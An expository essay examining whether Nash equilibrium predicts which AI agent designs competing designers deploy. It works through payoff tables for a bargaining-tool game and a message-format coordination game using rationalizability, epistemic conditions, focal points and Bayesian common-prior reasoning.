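# Does Nash equilibrium predict how designers choose AI agents?

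## Choosing an AI agent as a game

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal for someone over many steps. It may bargain over a contract, bid in an auction or set a shop's prices. Its designer is the person or firm that picks, configures or builds it, and its design is the combination of model, instructions, tools and training that the designer deploys. When several designers send agents into the same negotiation or market, each design's success depends on the others.

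Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. One of its standard tools is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a set of choices, one for each participant, from which nobody could gain by switching alone. Economists apply it to price competition, auctions, arms control and many other subjects. Some computer scientists now apply it to the choice of AI agent, and treat the equilibrium as a forecast of what rational designers will deploy. This use is questionable, because a designer often has only a vague idea of what its rivals are building.

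### Best replies, dominance and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Each payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about, including costs. When the outcome depends on chance, the player's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

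A player's best reply is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the player knows or guesses the others will do. A choice that is best whatever the others do is called dominant, and a player who has one doesn't need to predict what the others will do. Usually no choice is dominant, and the best reply depends on what the others choose.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium as a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) offers a test for this. If all players announce their choices at the same moment and nobody wants to reconsider, the choices form an equilibrium.

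In some games, no combination of choices passes the test. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. Nash allowed mixed strategies, which are probabilities over the available choices, and proved that every game with finitely many players and choices then has at least one equilibrium. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, van Damme (2014) points out that a mixed strategy can also express the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do, so nobody has to choose at random. This reading suits designers better, because a firm is unlikely to license a model at random, but its rival may well be unsure which one it licensed.

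### The agent design game

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a position paper of May 2026, apply this machinery to the choice of agent. Their players are designers, whom they call stakeholders. Each designer $i$ picks a design $a_i$ from a set $A_i$, which may cover models, prompts, tools and training settings. The agents then interact, and designer $i$ receives an expected payoff $u_i(a)$ that depends on the whole list $a$ of deployed designs. A list $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every designer $i$ and every alternative design $a_i'$,

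$$u_i(a^*) \ge u_i(a_i', a^*_{-i}),$$

where $a^*_{-i}$ stands for the designs of everyone else. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat such an equilibrium as "the benchmark prediction" of what rational designers will deploy.

The idea that a program's success depends on its opponents is older than language models. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) trace it to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The new part is the confidence that one can write the designers' problem as a table and solve it.

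Treating the choice of an AI agent as a game takes three assumptions. First, the list of possible designs is fixed and known. This seems reasonable for a menu of thirteen models, the case that Madmon and Tennenholtz solve with data from bargaining experiments, but it is unrealistic for all the prompts a firm might write. Second, the expected payoffs are known for every pairing of designs. As van Damme explains, the data of a game in this form are assumed to be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows the players, their options and their payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on. Third, designers maximize their expected payoff "given their competitors' choice of agents". This is the most demanding assumption, because a designer can maximize against a rival's choice only after seeing it or guessing it correctly, and designers normally choose before seeing what their rivals have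 chosen.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) models the same situation but drops many of these assumptions. It also has two layers, a base game that the LLMs play and a selection game that the deployers play, but the selection game repeats over many rounds. A deployer can't see its opponent's selection rule, which LLM the opponent chose, or what action that LLM took. It therefore can't compute a best reply, and has to adjust its selection policy from feedback each round.

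### The bargaining-tool example

Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate their game with two small examples. In the first, two designers send agents to negotiate a contract. Designer 1 chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Designer 2 has the same choice and can also switch on a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell below gives Designer 1's payoff, then Designer 2's.

| | Designer 1: expensive | Designer 1: cheap |
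|---|---|---|
| **Designer 2: expensive, no tool** | (3.91, 4.23) | (4.84, 2.24) |
| **Designer 2: cheap, no tool** | (3.41, 4.81) | (4.62, 3.85) |
| **Designer 2: expensive with tool** | (2.82, 4.64) | (4.05, 2.36) |
| **Designer 2: cheap with tool** | (2.51, 5.04) | (3.90, 3.90) |

The cheap model is dominant for Designer 1 because it gives a higher payoff than the expensive one in every row (4.84 against 3.91, 4.62 against 3.41, 4.05 against 2.82, and 3.90 against 2.51). The cheap model with the tool is dominant for Designer 2 because it gives the highest payoff in both the left column (5.04) and the right column (3.90). The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where each designer gets 3.90. Both would get more, 3.91 and 4.23, if they used expensive models and no tool. But neither can bring about that outcome alone, and each would gain by switching from it to a cheaper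 model.

The numbers behind the table show why. Two cheap models without the tool produce a joint surplus of 10, of which Designer 1 gets 55%. An expensive model would add 2.15 to the surplus, but Designer 1 would pay about 2.40 more for it and keep only a little over half of the increase. The tool adds 0.24 to the surplus and costs 0.91, so the two designers together lose money on it. But it shifts about eight percentage points of the surplus to Designer 2, who gains 0.05 while Designer 1 loses 0.72.

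The advantage of 0.05 is small. If the tool cost a tenth more, Designer 2 would do better without it against a cheap model, and the equilibrium would shift to two cheap models and no tool, with payoffs of about 4.62 and 3.85. A designer with a dominant strategy doesn't need to forecast its rival's choice, but it still needs accurate payoffs, and an error of that size in an estimated payoff would not be surprising with real agents.

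### The message-format example

In the second example, two designers each choose whether their negotiating agent will exchange messages in free language or in a structured format. Designer 1 has a powerful model and prefers free language. Designer 2 has a weaker model, pays more to process text, and prefers the structured format. If they choose different formats, the agents cannot work together and both designers lose.

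| | Free language | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Free language** | (5, 3) | (-2, -2) |
| **Structured** | (-2, -2) | (3, 5) |

This is the textbook game called the Battle of the Sexes. Neither designer has a dominant choice, because each one's best reply is to match the other. Both matching cells are equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favor either one. Nash noted that different equilibria can give the players different payoffs in games that aren't strictly competitive.

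There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let $p$ be the probability that Designer 1 chooses free language. Designer 2 expects $3p - 2(1-p)$ from free language and $-2p + 5(1-p)$ from structure, and mixes only if these are equal, which gives $p = 7/12$. The same calculation for Designer 1 gives a probability of 5/12 that Designer 2 chooses free language. Both designers do badly in this equilibrium. The formats clash slightly more than half the time, and each designer expects 11/12, well below the 3 that either could have had by giving way to the other. The mixture is also an odd plan of action, because Designer 1's probability depends only on Designer 2's payoffs, and once Designer 2 mixes as the equilibrium requires, Designer 1 has no reason to prefer 7/12 to any other probability.

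To choose correctly, Designer 1 needs to predict Designer 2's choice in the message-format example but not in the bargaining-tool example. In the message-format example, Designer 1 should pick free language if it thinks the chance that Designer 2 will do so is above 5/12 (about 42%), and structure if it thinks the chance is lower. If each designer expects the other to give way, both get -2.

An outsider can remove the designers' need to forecast each other's choice by changing the game, either through a trusted party that recommends the same format to both or through a promise of money. Madmon and Tennenholtz let a platform promise a bonus of 8 to whichever designer chose free language while the other chose structure. Free language then becomes dominant for both designers, so they both choose it and the platform never pays. The December 2025 version of the paper had a cheaper scheme, a bonus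 of 6 for Designer 1 alone. That makes free language dominant only for Designer 1, so Designer 2 still has to infer how Designer 1 will react to the bonus and respond accordingly. This small inference depends on Designer 2 knowing Designer 1's payoffs and trusting Designer 1 to be rational.

### The agents' own game

The payoffs in the first table came from formulas. For real designs, someone has to determine the payoffs, which depend on how the deployed agents play against one another. Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask whether games among such agents need new equilibrium concepts in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, but leave the question open.

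Part of their reason is that software can do things in a game that people cannot. An agent might, for example, read its opponent's source code and act on it. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betrayal is dominant although both players would gain from mutual cooperation. If the players submit programs that can read each other, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

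The same trick would add a second equilibrium to the bargaining-tool example. Each design could inspect the other first, run the expensive model without the tool if the other is set up to do likewise, and otherwise fall back on the cheap option. If both designers deploy such designs, they earn 3.91 and 4.23, and neither gains by deviating, although Designer 1 would lose less than 0.01 by doing so. The old equilibrium, at 3.90 each, remains. Nash's definition applies here unchanged. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, credits John von Neumann with the insight that a plan which reacts to the opponent is just another strategy a player can choose. But with these strategies added, the example no longer has dominant choices or a single prediction.

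Hadfield and Koh add that agents might manage their own memories, for instance by declining to record something, or might change their preferences in the middle of a game. They also think there is too little evidence on how agents behave to rely on. Researchers dispute whether language models have stable preferences, and few have studied how models revise their beliefs or what they believe about the beliefs of others. Some of the chapter's evidence is too old to tell us much about agents deployed today, such as the result that the best model of 2024 did only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning. However capable the models are, slight differences between human and machine behavior can grow large once many agents react to one another, and an agent's goal may differ slightly from the one its designer intended. A designer facing these problems is unsure of its own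 payoffs even before considering its rival's choice.

### Forecast, advice and benchmark

People use equilibria in at least three ways: as forecasts of what players will do, as advice to a player about what to do, and as benchmarks for judging a game's rules by where they would lead sensible players. All three are called "predictions", but evidence against one may not count against the others.

Recommending an equilibrium makes sense when the adviser is advising every player. Holt and Roth observe that if the recommendations do not form an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore its recommendation while the rest follow theirs. Equilibrium is less useful as advice to a single designer. In the message-format example, each format is part of an equilibrium, so telling a designer to play its part of one does not help it choose. And a designer with good reason to think its rival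 is making a mistake should choose the best response to that mistake.

Myerson gives the best defense of using equilibrium as a benchmark. He argues that someone looking for flaws in an institution should assume that the people in it are rational and understand their situation, because any harm that turns up is then the fault of the institution and calls for reform rather than better-educated people. Holt and Roth go further and argue that an equilibrium is useful even where it predicts badly, since it shows where cooperation will be hard to sustain. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly use equilibria as benchmarks. They show, for example, that if a platform bans the price tool, the equilibrium moves to two cheap models, and the designers' combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. But the ban delivers that gain only if designers would otherwise have used the tool, so putting a number on a reform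 still requires predicting what designers would do.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, regards game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behavior. But whether designers will choose the agents that Nash equilibrium predicts is a question about behavior, so that prediction needs its own justification.

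Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) note in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that both appear in the closing pages of his doctoral thesis and in none of his other publications. In one, which he called "mass action", large populations play the game repeatedly and people learn from experience which choices work well. If the frequencies of the various choices settle down, they settle at an equilibrium. That might fit firms that revise their agents every week, but it gives no reason to expect equilibrium from a firm about to deploy for the first time.

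The other justification relies on reason alone. As van Damme puts it, if a theory of rational play prescribes exactly one solution and the players know the theory, they will conform to the solution only if it is an equilibrium, because otherwise somebody would do better by departing from it. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a prediction everyone knows and believes must be an equilibrium, not that such a prediction exists. In the bargaining-tool example, dominance provides one. In the message-format example, a theory that selects free language and a theory that selects the structured format both meet the equilibrium requirement, and the argument gives Designer 1 no reason to expect Designer 2 to believe either.

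## What rational designers can deduce about one another

Many game theorists have held that rational players choose equilibrium strategies, even in a game they have never played before. Van Basshuysen (2021), in *Rationality in games and institutions*, calls this the classical view and quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1985 described Nash equilibrium as "the embodiment of the idea that economic agents are rational". If this view is right, a firm that knows the payoffs and believes its rivals are rational has no good reason to deploy a design that is not part of any equilibrium.

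### From rationality to equilibrium

Written out for designers, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each designer picks the design with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about what the others will deploy.
2. The payoffs and every designer's rationality are common knowledge.
3. From this knowledge, each designer can work out what the others will deploy.
4. So each designer's choice is a best reply to what the others really deploy, and the choices form a Nash equilibrium.

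The conclusion follows if the forecasts are correct. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, points out that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept consistent with players both maximizing their expected payoffs and forecasting one another correctly. The third premise is the weak one. A designer who knows that a rival is rational can infer that the rival will act sensibly on its beliefs, but may still have no idea what those beliefs are.

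Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argues that when a player must choose before seeing the others' choices, the choice is rational if a consistent set of beliefs justifies it, whether or not it turns out to be the best one. Equilibrium requires a further assumption about what players expect, which may be plausible in one game and implausible in another. Bernheim cites an older remark by Luce and Raiffa to the same effect. If my opponent might depart from the equilibrium, it can be rational for me to depart too, and my opponent's departure may then have been rational as well.

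### Rationalizable choices

Bernheim (1984) and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what players can deduce if they assume only that everyone is rational and that this is common knowledge. They called the answer rationalizability. A choice is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will choose, where that belief gives weight only to choices that are themselves best replies to some belief, and so on without end.

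One can find the rationalizable choices by elimination. Let $R_i^0$ be all the designs open to designer $i$. Then, for each round $k$, let

$$R_i^{k+1} = \{a_i \in R_i^k : a_i \text{ is a best reply to some probability distribution over } R_{-i}^k\},$$

where $R_{-i}^k$ contains the combinations of rival designs that have survived so far. The first round removes every design that no belief could justify. The second removes designs that made sense only against a rival foolish enough to pick something already removed. The designs that survive every round are the rationalizable ones.

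With two players, this procedure gives the same result as repeatedly deleting dominated choices. A choice is dominated if some other choice, or some random mixture of choices, does better whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, the result can depend on whether a player may believe that its rivals' choices are correlated. Bernheim does not allow such beliefs, which can remove additional choices.

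The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes the central theorem. If players are rational and commonly believe that they all are, each will make a choice that survives repeated deletion of dominated choices. Conversely, for any combination of surviving choices, there are beliefs under which rational players who commonly believe in one another's rationality would make those choices. Rationality and common belief in it therefore cannot rule out any of the surviving choices.

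In the bargaining-tool example, one round of elimination leaves the cheap model for Designer 1 and the cheap model with the tool for Designer 2, which is the Nash prediction. In the message-format example, elimination removes nothing, because each format is a best reply when the other designer uses it. Rational play can therefore lead to any of the four cells in the table.

Suppose that both designers insist on their favorite format. Designer 1 deploys free language because it thinks Designer 2 expects free language and will therefore deploy it too. Designer 2 deploys the structured format because it thinks Designer 1 expects structure and will adapt. Each designer assumes the other is responding sensibly to a sensible belief, and either chain of beliefs can go on forever. Both designers lose 2. They also lose 2 if both accommodate, with Designer 1 switching to structure and Designer 2 to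 free language because each expects the other to insist. Neither pair has made an error of logic, and a cleverer designer would do no better because it would still lack information about its rival.

### A game with one equilibrium and nine rationalizable outcomes

Rationality can fail to lead players to an equilibrium even when a game has only one. In Maskin's example, Player 1 chooses a row and Player 2 chooses a column.

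| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (0, 7) | (2, 5) | (7, 0) |
| $a_2$ | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (5, 2) |
| $a_3$ | (7, 0) | (2, 5) | (0, 7) |

The equilibrium is the middle cell, where each player gets 3 and would get only 2 by switching alone. But Player 1 can also justify $a_1$, which is the best reply to $b_3$. Player 2 would choose $b_3$ if it expected $a_3$, Player 1 would choose $a_3$ if it expected $b_1$, and Player 2 would choose $b_1$ if it expected $a_1$, the choice we started with. These four choices are therefore rationalizable, as are the two middle choices, so rational play can result in any of the nine cells.

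Bernheim uses a game with the same circle of beliefs and notes that the players might prefer to avoid the equilibrium. If they keep to the four corners and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, compared with 3 in equilibrium. But neither has a reason to stay in the corners. In Maskin's table, a player who thinks its opponent is equally likely to choose either outer option expects 3.5 from an outer option and 5 from the middle one. Even a player who is sure that its opponent will avoid the middle should choose an outer option only if it is at least 5/7 (about 71%) sure which one the opponent will choose. Designers without strong views about each other would probably both choose the middle here, as Nash equilibrium predicts. They would do so because the middle option does well against vague beliefs, even though logic doesn't require them to choose it.

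### What designers would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, look for the least that players must know for equilibrium to follow. They start with a result that nearly restates the definition. If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. Designers who choose at the same time do not know each other's choices, so Aumann and Brandenburger turn to what players think about each other.

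They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' choices that player's conjecture. In their sense, a player knows something if the player assigns it probability 1. Something is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. Unlike common knowledge, mutual knowledge does not require any player to know that the others know it.

By their theorem for two players, if both players know the payoffs of both, know that both are rational, and know both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Let $\phi_1$ be Designer 1's conjecture about Designer 2, and $\phi_2$ be Designer 2's conjecture about Designer 1. The equilibrium is the pair $(\phi_2, \phi_1)$, where $\phi_2$ is treated as Designer 1's mixed strategy and $\phi_1$ as Designer 2's.

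The proof starts with any design that Designer 2 thinks Designer 1 might deploy. Designer 2 knows Designer 1's conjecture $\phi_1$ and payoffs, and knows that Designer 1 is rational. The design must therefore be a best reply to $\phi_1$, since Designer 2 would otherwise have ruled it out. The same reasoning holds with the designers swapped, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best replies to the other.

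With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, so they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. This prior must give positive probability to a situation in which the payoffs and everyone's rationality are mutual knowledge and the conjectures are common knowledge. Then, for each player $j$, all the other players hold the same conjecture $\sigma_j$ about what $j$ will do, and $(\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

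Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that these extra assumptions matter. Two players play matching pennies while a third chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the sure payoff. If the third player instead thinks the coins will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 and the third player takes it, despite agreeing with everyone else that each coin taken separately is equally likely to show heads or tails. Without a common prior, the players can hold these views even when the payoffs, their conjectures and their rationality are all common knowledge. A designer with two competitors could easily be in the third player's position if it suspects that whatever leads one competitor to a design will also lead the other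 to it.

Even for two designers, the theorem shows only that their conjectures form an equilibrium, and their choices need not match. In the message-format example, their conjectures might be the mixed-equilibrium probabilities, and each might know the other's conjecture. All the conditions would then hold, but both designers would be indifferent between the formats and could still deploy different ones. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can reach an equilibrium by accident, so designers who do not meet the conditions may still reach one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

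Competing designers would find one of these conditions, knowing the rival's payoffs, difficult but not impossible to meet. Designer 1 would have to know that Designer 2 runs a weaker model and pays more to process text, and it might learn this from published prices or from experience of the rival's products. Maskin is skeptical about ordinary markets, observing that the timing, the possible moves and the payoffs are all unclear to Ford, Chrysler and General Motors as they compete. He is more hopeful when somebody has designed the game and announced its rules, as the operator of a platform for negotiating agents would. Even then, a designer could not learn from the rules what its rival pays for computing or how much the rival values a deal.

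Certainty that a rival is rational is also a demanding condition. A firm may stay with its usual model supplier out of habit. If a competitor assigns even a small probability to this, it does not know, in Aumann and Brandenburger's sense, that the firm is rational.

The hardest condition to meet is that each designer knows its rival's conjecture, meaning what the rival expects it to do. When both designers insist on their own format, Designer 1 is sure that Designer 2 will use free language, and Designer 2 is sure that Designer 1 will use the structured format. If Designer 1 learned what Designer 2 expected, it would realize that Designer 2 was going to deploy the structured format. The mismatch is possible only because neither designer knows what the other expects.

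Aumann and Brandenburger use the example of a woman buying a car to show how one player could know what another expects of her. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and if she has seen the same statistics, she knows what he expects. Aumann and Brandenburger add that they "don't want to make too much of" this example. Designers of AI agents could likewise know what others expect of them if they all read the same figures on which models and formats firms in their industry use. But the figures would have to cover similar firms in a similar situation, and none would exist for a new kind of deployment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing criticism of Nash equilibrium for requiring correct beliefs about others' choices, which players who choose simultaneously seem to lack. It says a shared history or culture might supply those beliefs, particularly in games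 of coordination.

### When elimination is enough

The case for predicting equilibrium is strongest in a game where elimination leaves a single outcome. Designers then don't need to communicate or know what each other expects. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give an example in which two AI agents each supply one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if the parts are equally good. The game is the same if two designers choose the quality levels and receive these payoffs.

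If both choose 7, each gets 9. But a designer that expects its rival to choose 7 does better by choosing 6, which gets it 10. No belief about the rival makes 7 the best reply. If the designer thinks the rival might choose 6 or 7, then 6 is better than 7. If it is certain that the rival will choose something lower, it does better to match the highest quality it thinks the rival might choose. Once 7 is ruled out, the same argument removes 6, then 5, and so on, until after seven rounds only zero quality remains and each designer gets 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the game as a warning, because the agents care almost entirely about the quality of the service and still reduce it to zero.

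The deduction is valid, but each round after the first requires another layer of confidence. A designer needs only its own rationality to rule out 7. To rule out 6, it must also be sure that its rival is rational. To rule out 1, it needs six layers of beliefs about beliefs. Suppose a designer thinks its rival will naively choose 7 with probability $p$ and otherwise choose 0. Choosing 6 brings $10p$ on average and choosing 0 brings $4p + 2(1-p)$, so 6 is better when $p$ exceeds 1/4. Bernheim himself doubted that people check their beliefs through enough layers for such arguments to be reliable in practice.

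The bargaining-tool example needs none of these layers, because both designers have a dominant choice. The scheme in which a platform offers a bonus of 6 to Designer 1 alone needs one, because Designer 2 has to trust Designer 1 to respond to the bonus. Both predictions are much safer than the prediction of zero quality, although each of the three is the only rationalizable outcome of its game. Maskin notes that someone who sets the rules can often make only one outcome rationalizable, if achieving the goal approximately is enough. A platform that wants to rely on the equilibrium prediction would do well to aim for a single rationalizable outcome that takes as few rounds of elimination as possible to reach.

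The number of competitors can matter as much as the number of layers. Bernheim considers firms that choose how much to produce, with a constant cost per unit and a price that falls linearly with total output. A monopolist would produce $m$, and no firm ever has reason to produce more. With two firms, each therefore expects at most $m$ from its rival and produces at least $m/2$. Expecting at least $m/2$ from the rival, each then produces at most $3m/4$. Every round halves the range until only the equilibrium output, $2m/3$, is left. With three firms, elimination cannot narrow the range from zero to $m$. A firm that expects $m$ from each of the other two expects the price to fall to cost, so its best reply is to produce nothing, while a firm that expects nothing from them should produce $m$. Every output in the range is then rationalizable, although there is still only one equilibrium. So even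 if the equilibrium is the only rationalizable outcome with two designers, it may not be when a third enters.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

If designers can talk beforehand, they might agree on what to deploy. If the agreement is an equilibrium, no court needs to enforce it, because no designer gains by breaking it alone. Bernheim accepts that players who have reached such an agreement will probably keep it. A player might still break it, expecting the other to do the same, but this seems far-fetched once they have agreed.

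Aumann found a flaw in this defense in 1990, and Maskin retells his example. Player 1 chooses a row.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | (9, 9) | (0, 8) |
| **D** | (8, 0) | (7, 7) |

Both (U, L) and (D, R) are equilibria, and both players prefer (U, L). So Player 1 announces that it will play U. But Player 1 gains if Player 2 plays L, whether Player 1 itself plays U or D. It would therefore make the same announcement if it were planning to play D, so Player 2 learns nothing from it. Playing L is also risky for Player 2, who should do it only if the chance that Player 1 plays U is above 7/8.

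Talk would be more useful in the message-format example. A mismatch hurts both designers, so one that has decided on a format wants its rival to know, which makes its announcement believable. But each designer would like to announce first, and if they announce different formats at the same moment, they still have no shared format. Bernheim makes a more general point in a footnote: the bargaining that leads to an agreement is presumably a game too, so an appeal to agreement may assume what it is meant to explain. The defense also does not apply to designers that do not communicate, such as firms that keep their prompts and tools secret from competitors.

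### Focal points and rules for choosing an equilibrium

People can sometimes coordinate without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who must meet in New York City without having arranged a place. In Bernheim's retelling, people from similar backgrounds generally succeed, with natives going to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. A choice that stands out like this is called a focal point. An equilibrium can also stand out because of its payoffs. If two players each get 9 from one equilibrium, 1 from another and nothing if their choices don't match, Maskin thinks the better equilibrium is the obvious choice.

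This is the most promising defense for designers who choose without communicating, but it depends on their having the same sense of what is obvious. In Bernheim's example, a native has to meet a tourist, and when each knows the other's habit, no choice stands out. Two firms whose engineers learned from the same documentation might both treat its default message format as the natural one, while a bank and a start-up might each have a different default in mind. The payoffs in the message-format example don't favor either format, because the two equilibria are symmetric. Bernheim concludes that whether players recognize the same focal point depends on psychology, not rationality.

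John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to replace intuition with a general theory. According to van Basshuysen, their 1988 theory selects exactly one equilibrium in a large class of games, including every game that can be written as a table of payoffs. One of its principles, payoff dominance, favors an equilibrium that is better for everyone. Van Basshuysen adds that the theory does little to justify the claim that rational players will reach that equilibrium. Some philosophers and economists appeal to team reasoning to justify it, in which each player asks "what should we do?" and then does its part.

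Neither principle can settle the message-format example. No equilibrium there is better for both designers, and a team that cared about the total payoff would get 8 from either matching cell. More generally, a selection rule that uses only the payoffs and treats the designers alike cannot select one matching equilibrium over the other, because swapping both the designers and the formats leaves the game the same but exchanges the two equilibria. Such a rule can select only the mixed equilibrium, in which both designers do badly. A rule that does better has to use something outside the table, such as an industry standard or a convention about who gives way, and it works only if both designers follow it and expect each other to. Bernheim argues that even a theory that always selected one equilibrium would be a hypothesis about psychology, relevant only if it captured what everyone already finds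 salient.

Choosing which equilibrium to play is called the equilibrium selection problem, and a designer that ignores it can lose heavily. If each designer lost 1,000 instead of 2 from a mismatch in the message-format example, the two matching cells would still be equilibria, and a designer could still play its part of one while its rival played its part of the other. A design can therefore be part of an equilibrium and still do arbitrarily badly. Bernheim describes a further possibility with three players. A player may think that one opponent expects the first equilibrium and the other expects the second, and its best reply to that combination may belong to neither.

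The problem grows when the same agents meet repeatedly. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that repeating a game can make cooperation an equilibrium, because players can threaten to punish betrayal later. But the same threats can also sustain a vast number of other equilibria, with almost any division of the gains that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if everyone else tried to harm it. Even designers with the same idea of fairness can therefore train agents that fail to coordinate. Suppose two designers each want their agents to split the gains from the message-format game equally by alternating between the formats. One trains its agents to start with free language, and the other trains them to start with structure. Either schedule is an equilibrium if both sides follow it, and each designer then averages 4 per round. But if each agent keeps to its own schedule, they mismatch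 in every round. Neither designer would discover this by testing its agents against copies of themselves, because in those tests the formats always match.

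## Rival designs that are uncertain or unforeseen

In the examples so far, both designers knew the whole table and were unsure only of the rival's choice. Real designers may not know the whole table. A firm may know that its competitor runs one of three models but not which one, or not what the competitor pays to run it. It can then list the possibilities and assign a probability to each. But the competitor may also deploy a design the firm has never thought of, as happened in a negotiation competition for AI agents, and the firm can't assign a probability to that. Game theorists call this unawareness, and it weakens the Nash prediction more than ordinary uncertainty does.

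### Types and the common prior

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, worked out the standard treatment of a known list. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. Firm 1's best price depends on what it thinks Firm 2's costs are, what it thinks Firm 2 believes about Firm 1's costs, and so on through endless layers of beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi thought a model that included every layer would be hopelessly cumbersome.

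He dealt with this by imagining that a lottery picked each firm from a population of possible firms before the game began. Each possible firm is a type, defined by its costs, its resources and what it knows about the other firm. A firm sees its own type but not its rival's, as a card player sees only her own hand. Both firms know the lottery's odds, which are their common prior. The endless layers of belief then all follow from this one probability distribution.

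For designers, a type $t_i$ might cover the models that designer $i$ has licensed, what it pays to run them and how much it values a deal. Let $p$ be the common prior over everyone's types. A strategy $s_i$ now names a design for each type that designer $i$ might be. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every designer $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative design $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}); t\big) \ge \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(a_i', s_{-i}(t_{-i}); t\big).$$

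Here $p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ is the probability that designer $i$ assigns to the rivals' types after learning its own. Whatever its type, each designer picks the design that does best on average, given how likely the rival types are and what each would deploy.

In the bargaining-tool example, suppose that only Designer 2 knows what the price tool costs. Designer 2 switches the tool on at the usual price and leaves it off if the price is 10% higher. Designer 1 deploys the cheap model in either case, because that model is dominant. The prediction for each type of Designer 2 therefore doesn't depend on Designer 1's prior.

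In the message-format example, the prior determines whether the designers can settle on free language. Let $q$ be the probability that Designer 2 has built its systems around the structured format and can't use anything else. Otherwise, Designer 2 is flexible and has the payoffs in the original table. Designer 1 chooses free language only if it sees at least a 5/12 chance that Designer 2 will too. If $q$ is above 7/12, Designer 1 therefore chooses the structured format whatever a flexible Designer 2 would do. A flexible Designer 2 can predict this and chooses the structured format too, so there is only one equilibrium, whereas the original game had more than one. If $q$ is below 7/12, there is also an equilibrium in which Designer 1 and a flexible Designer 2 both use free language, and Designer 1 accepts a clash with probability $q$.

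The flexible type can work this out only because it knows $q$, and so knows how worried Designer 1 is. Suppose instead that Designer 1 puts $q$ at 0.7, while Designer 2, which is in fact flexible, thinks Designer 1 puts it at 0.1 and will insist on free language. Designer 1 deploys the structured format, Designer 2 deploys free language, and each loses 2. Both reasoned correctly from their own beliefs, but they lacked a common prior, which would have given Designer 2 the right idea of what Designer 1 believed.

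### Why should designers share a prior?

The usual defense of assuming a common prior is that people differ in their probabilities only because they have received different information. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* calls this the Harsanyi doctrine, on which everyone is "created equal" in their probability assessments before any information arrives. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let utility functions differ between people but resist letting probabilities differ, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each individual. Harsanyi didn't think a common prior always exists. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III*, he separates consistent games, in which some common prior could have produced everyone's beliefs, from inconsistent games, in which none could. He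 advised assuming consistency unless there is a special reason not to.

Designers of AI agents have no long shared record of how such agents behave. An agent's beliefs about its opponents may also depend on training choices that its designer never thought of as setting a prior.

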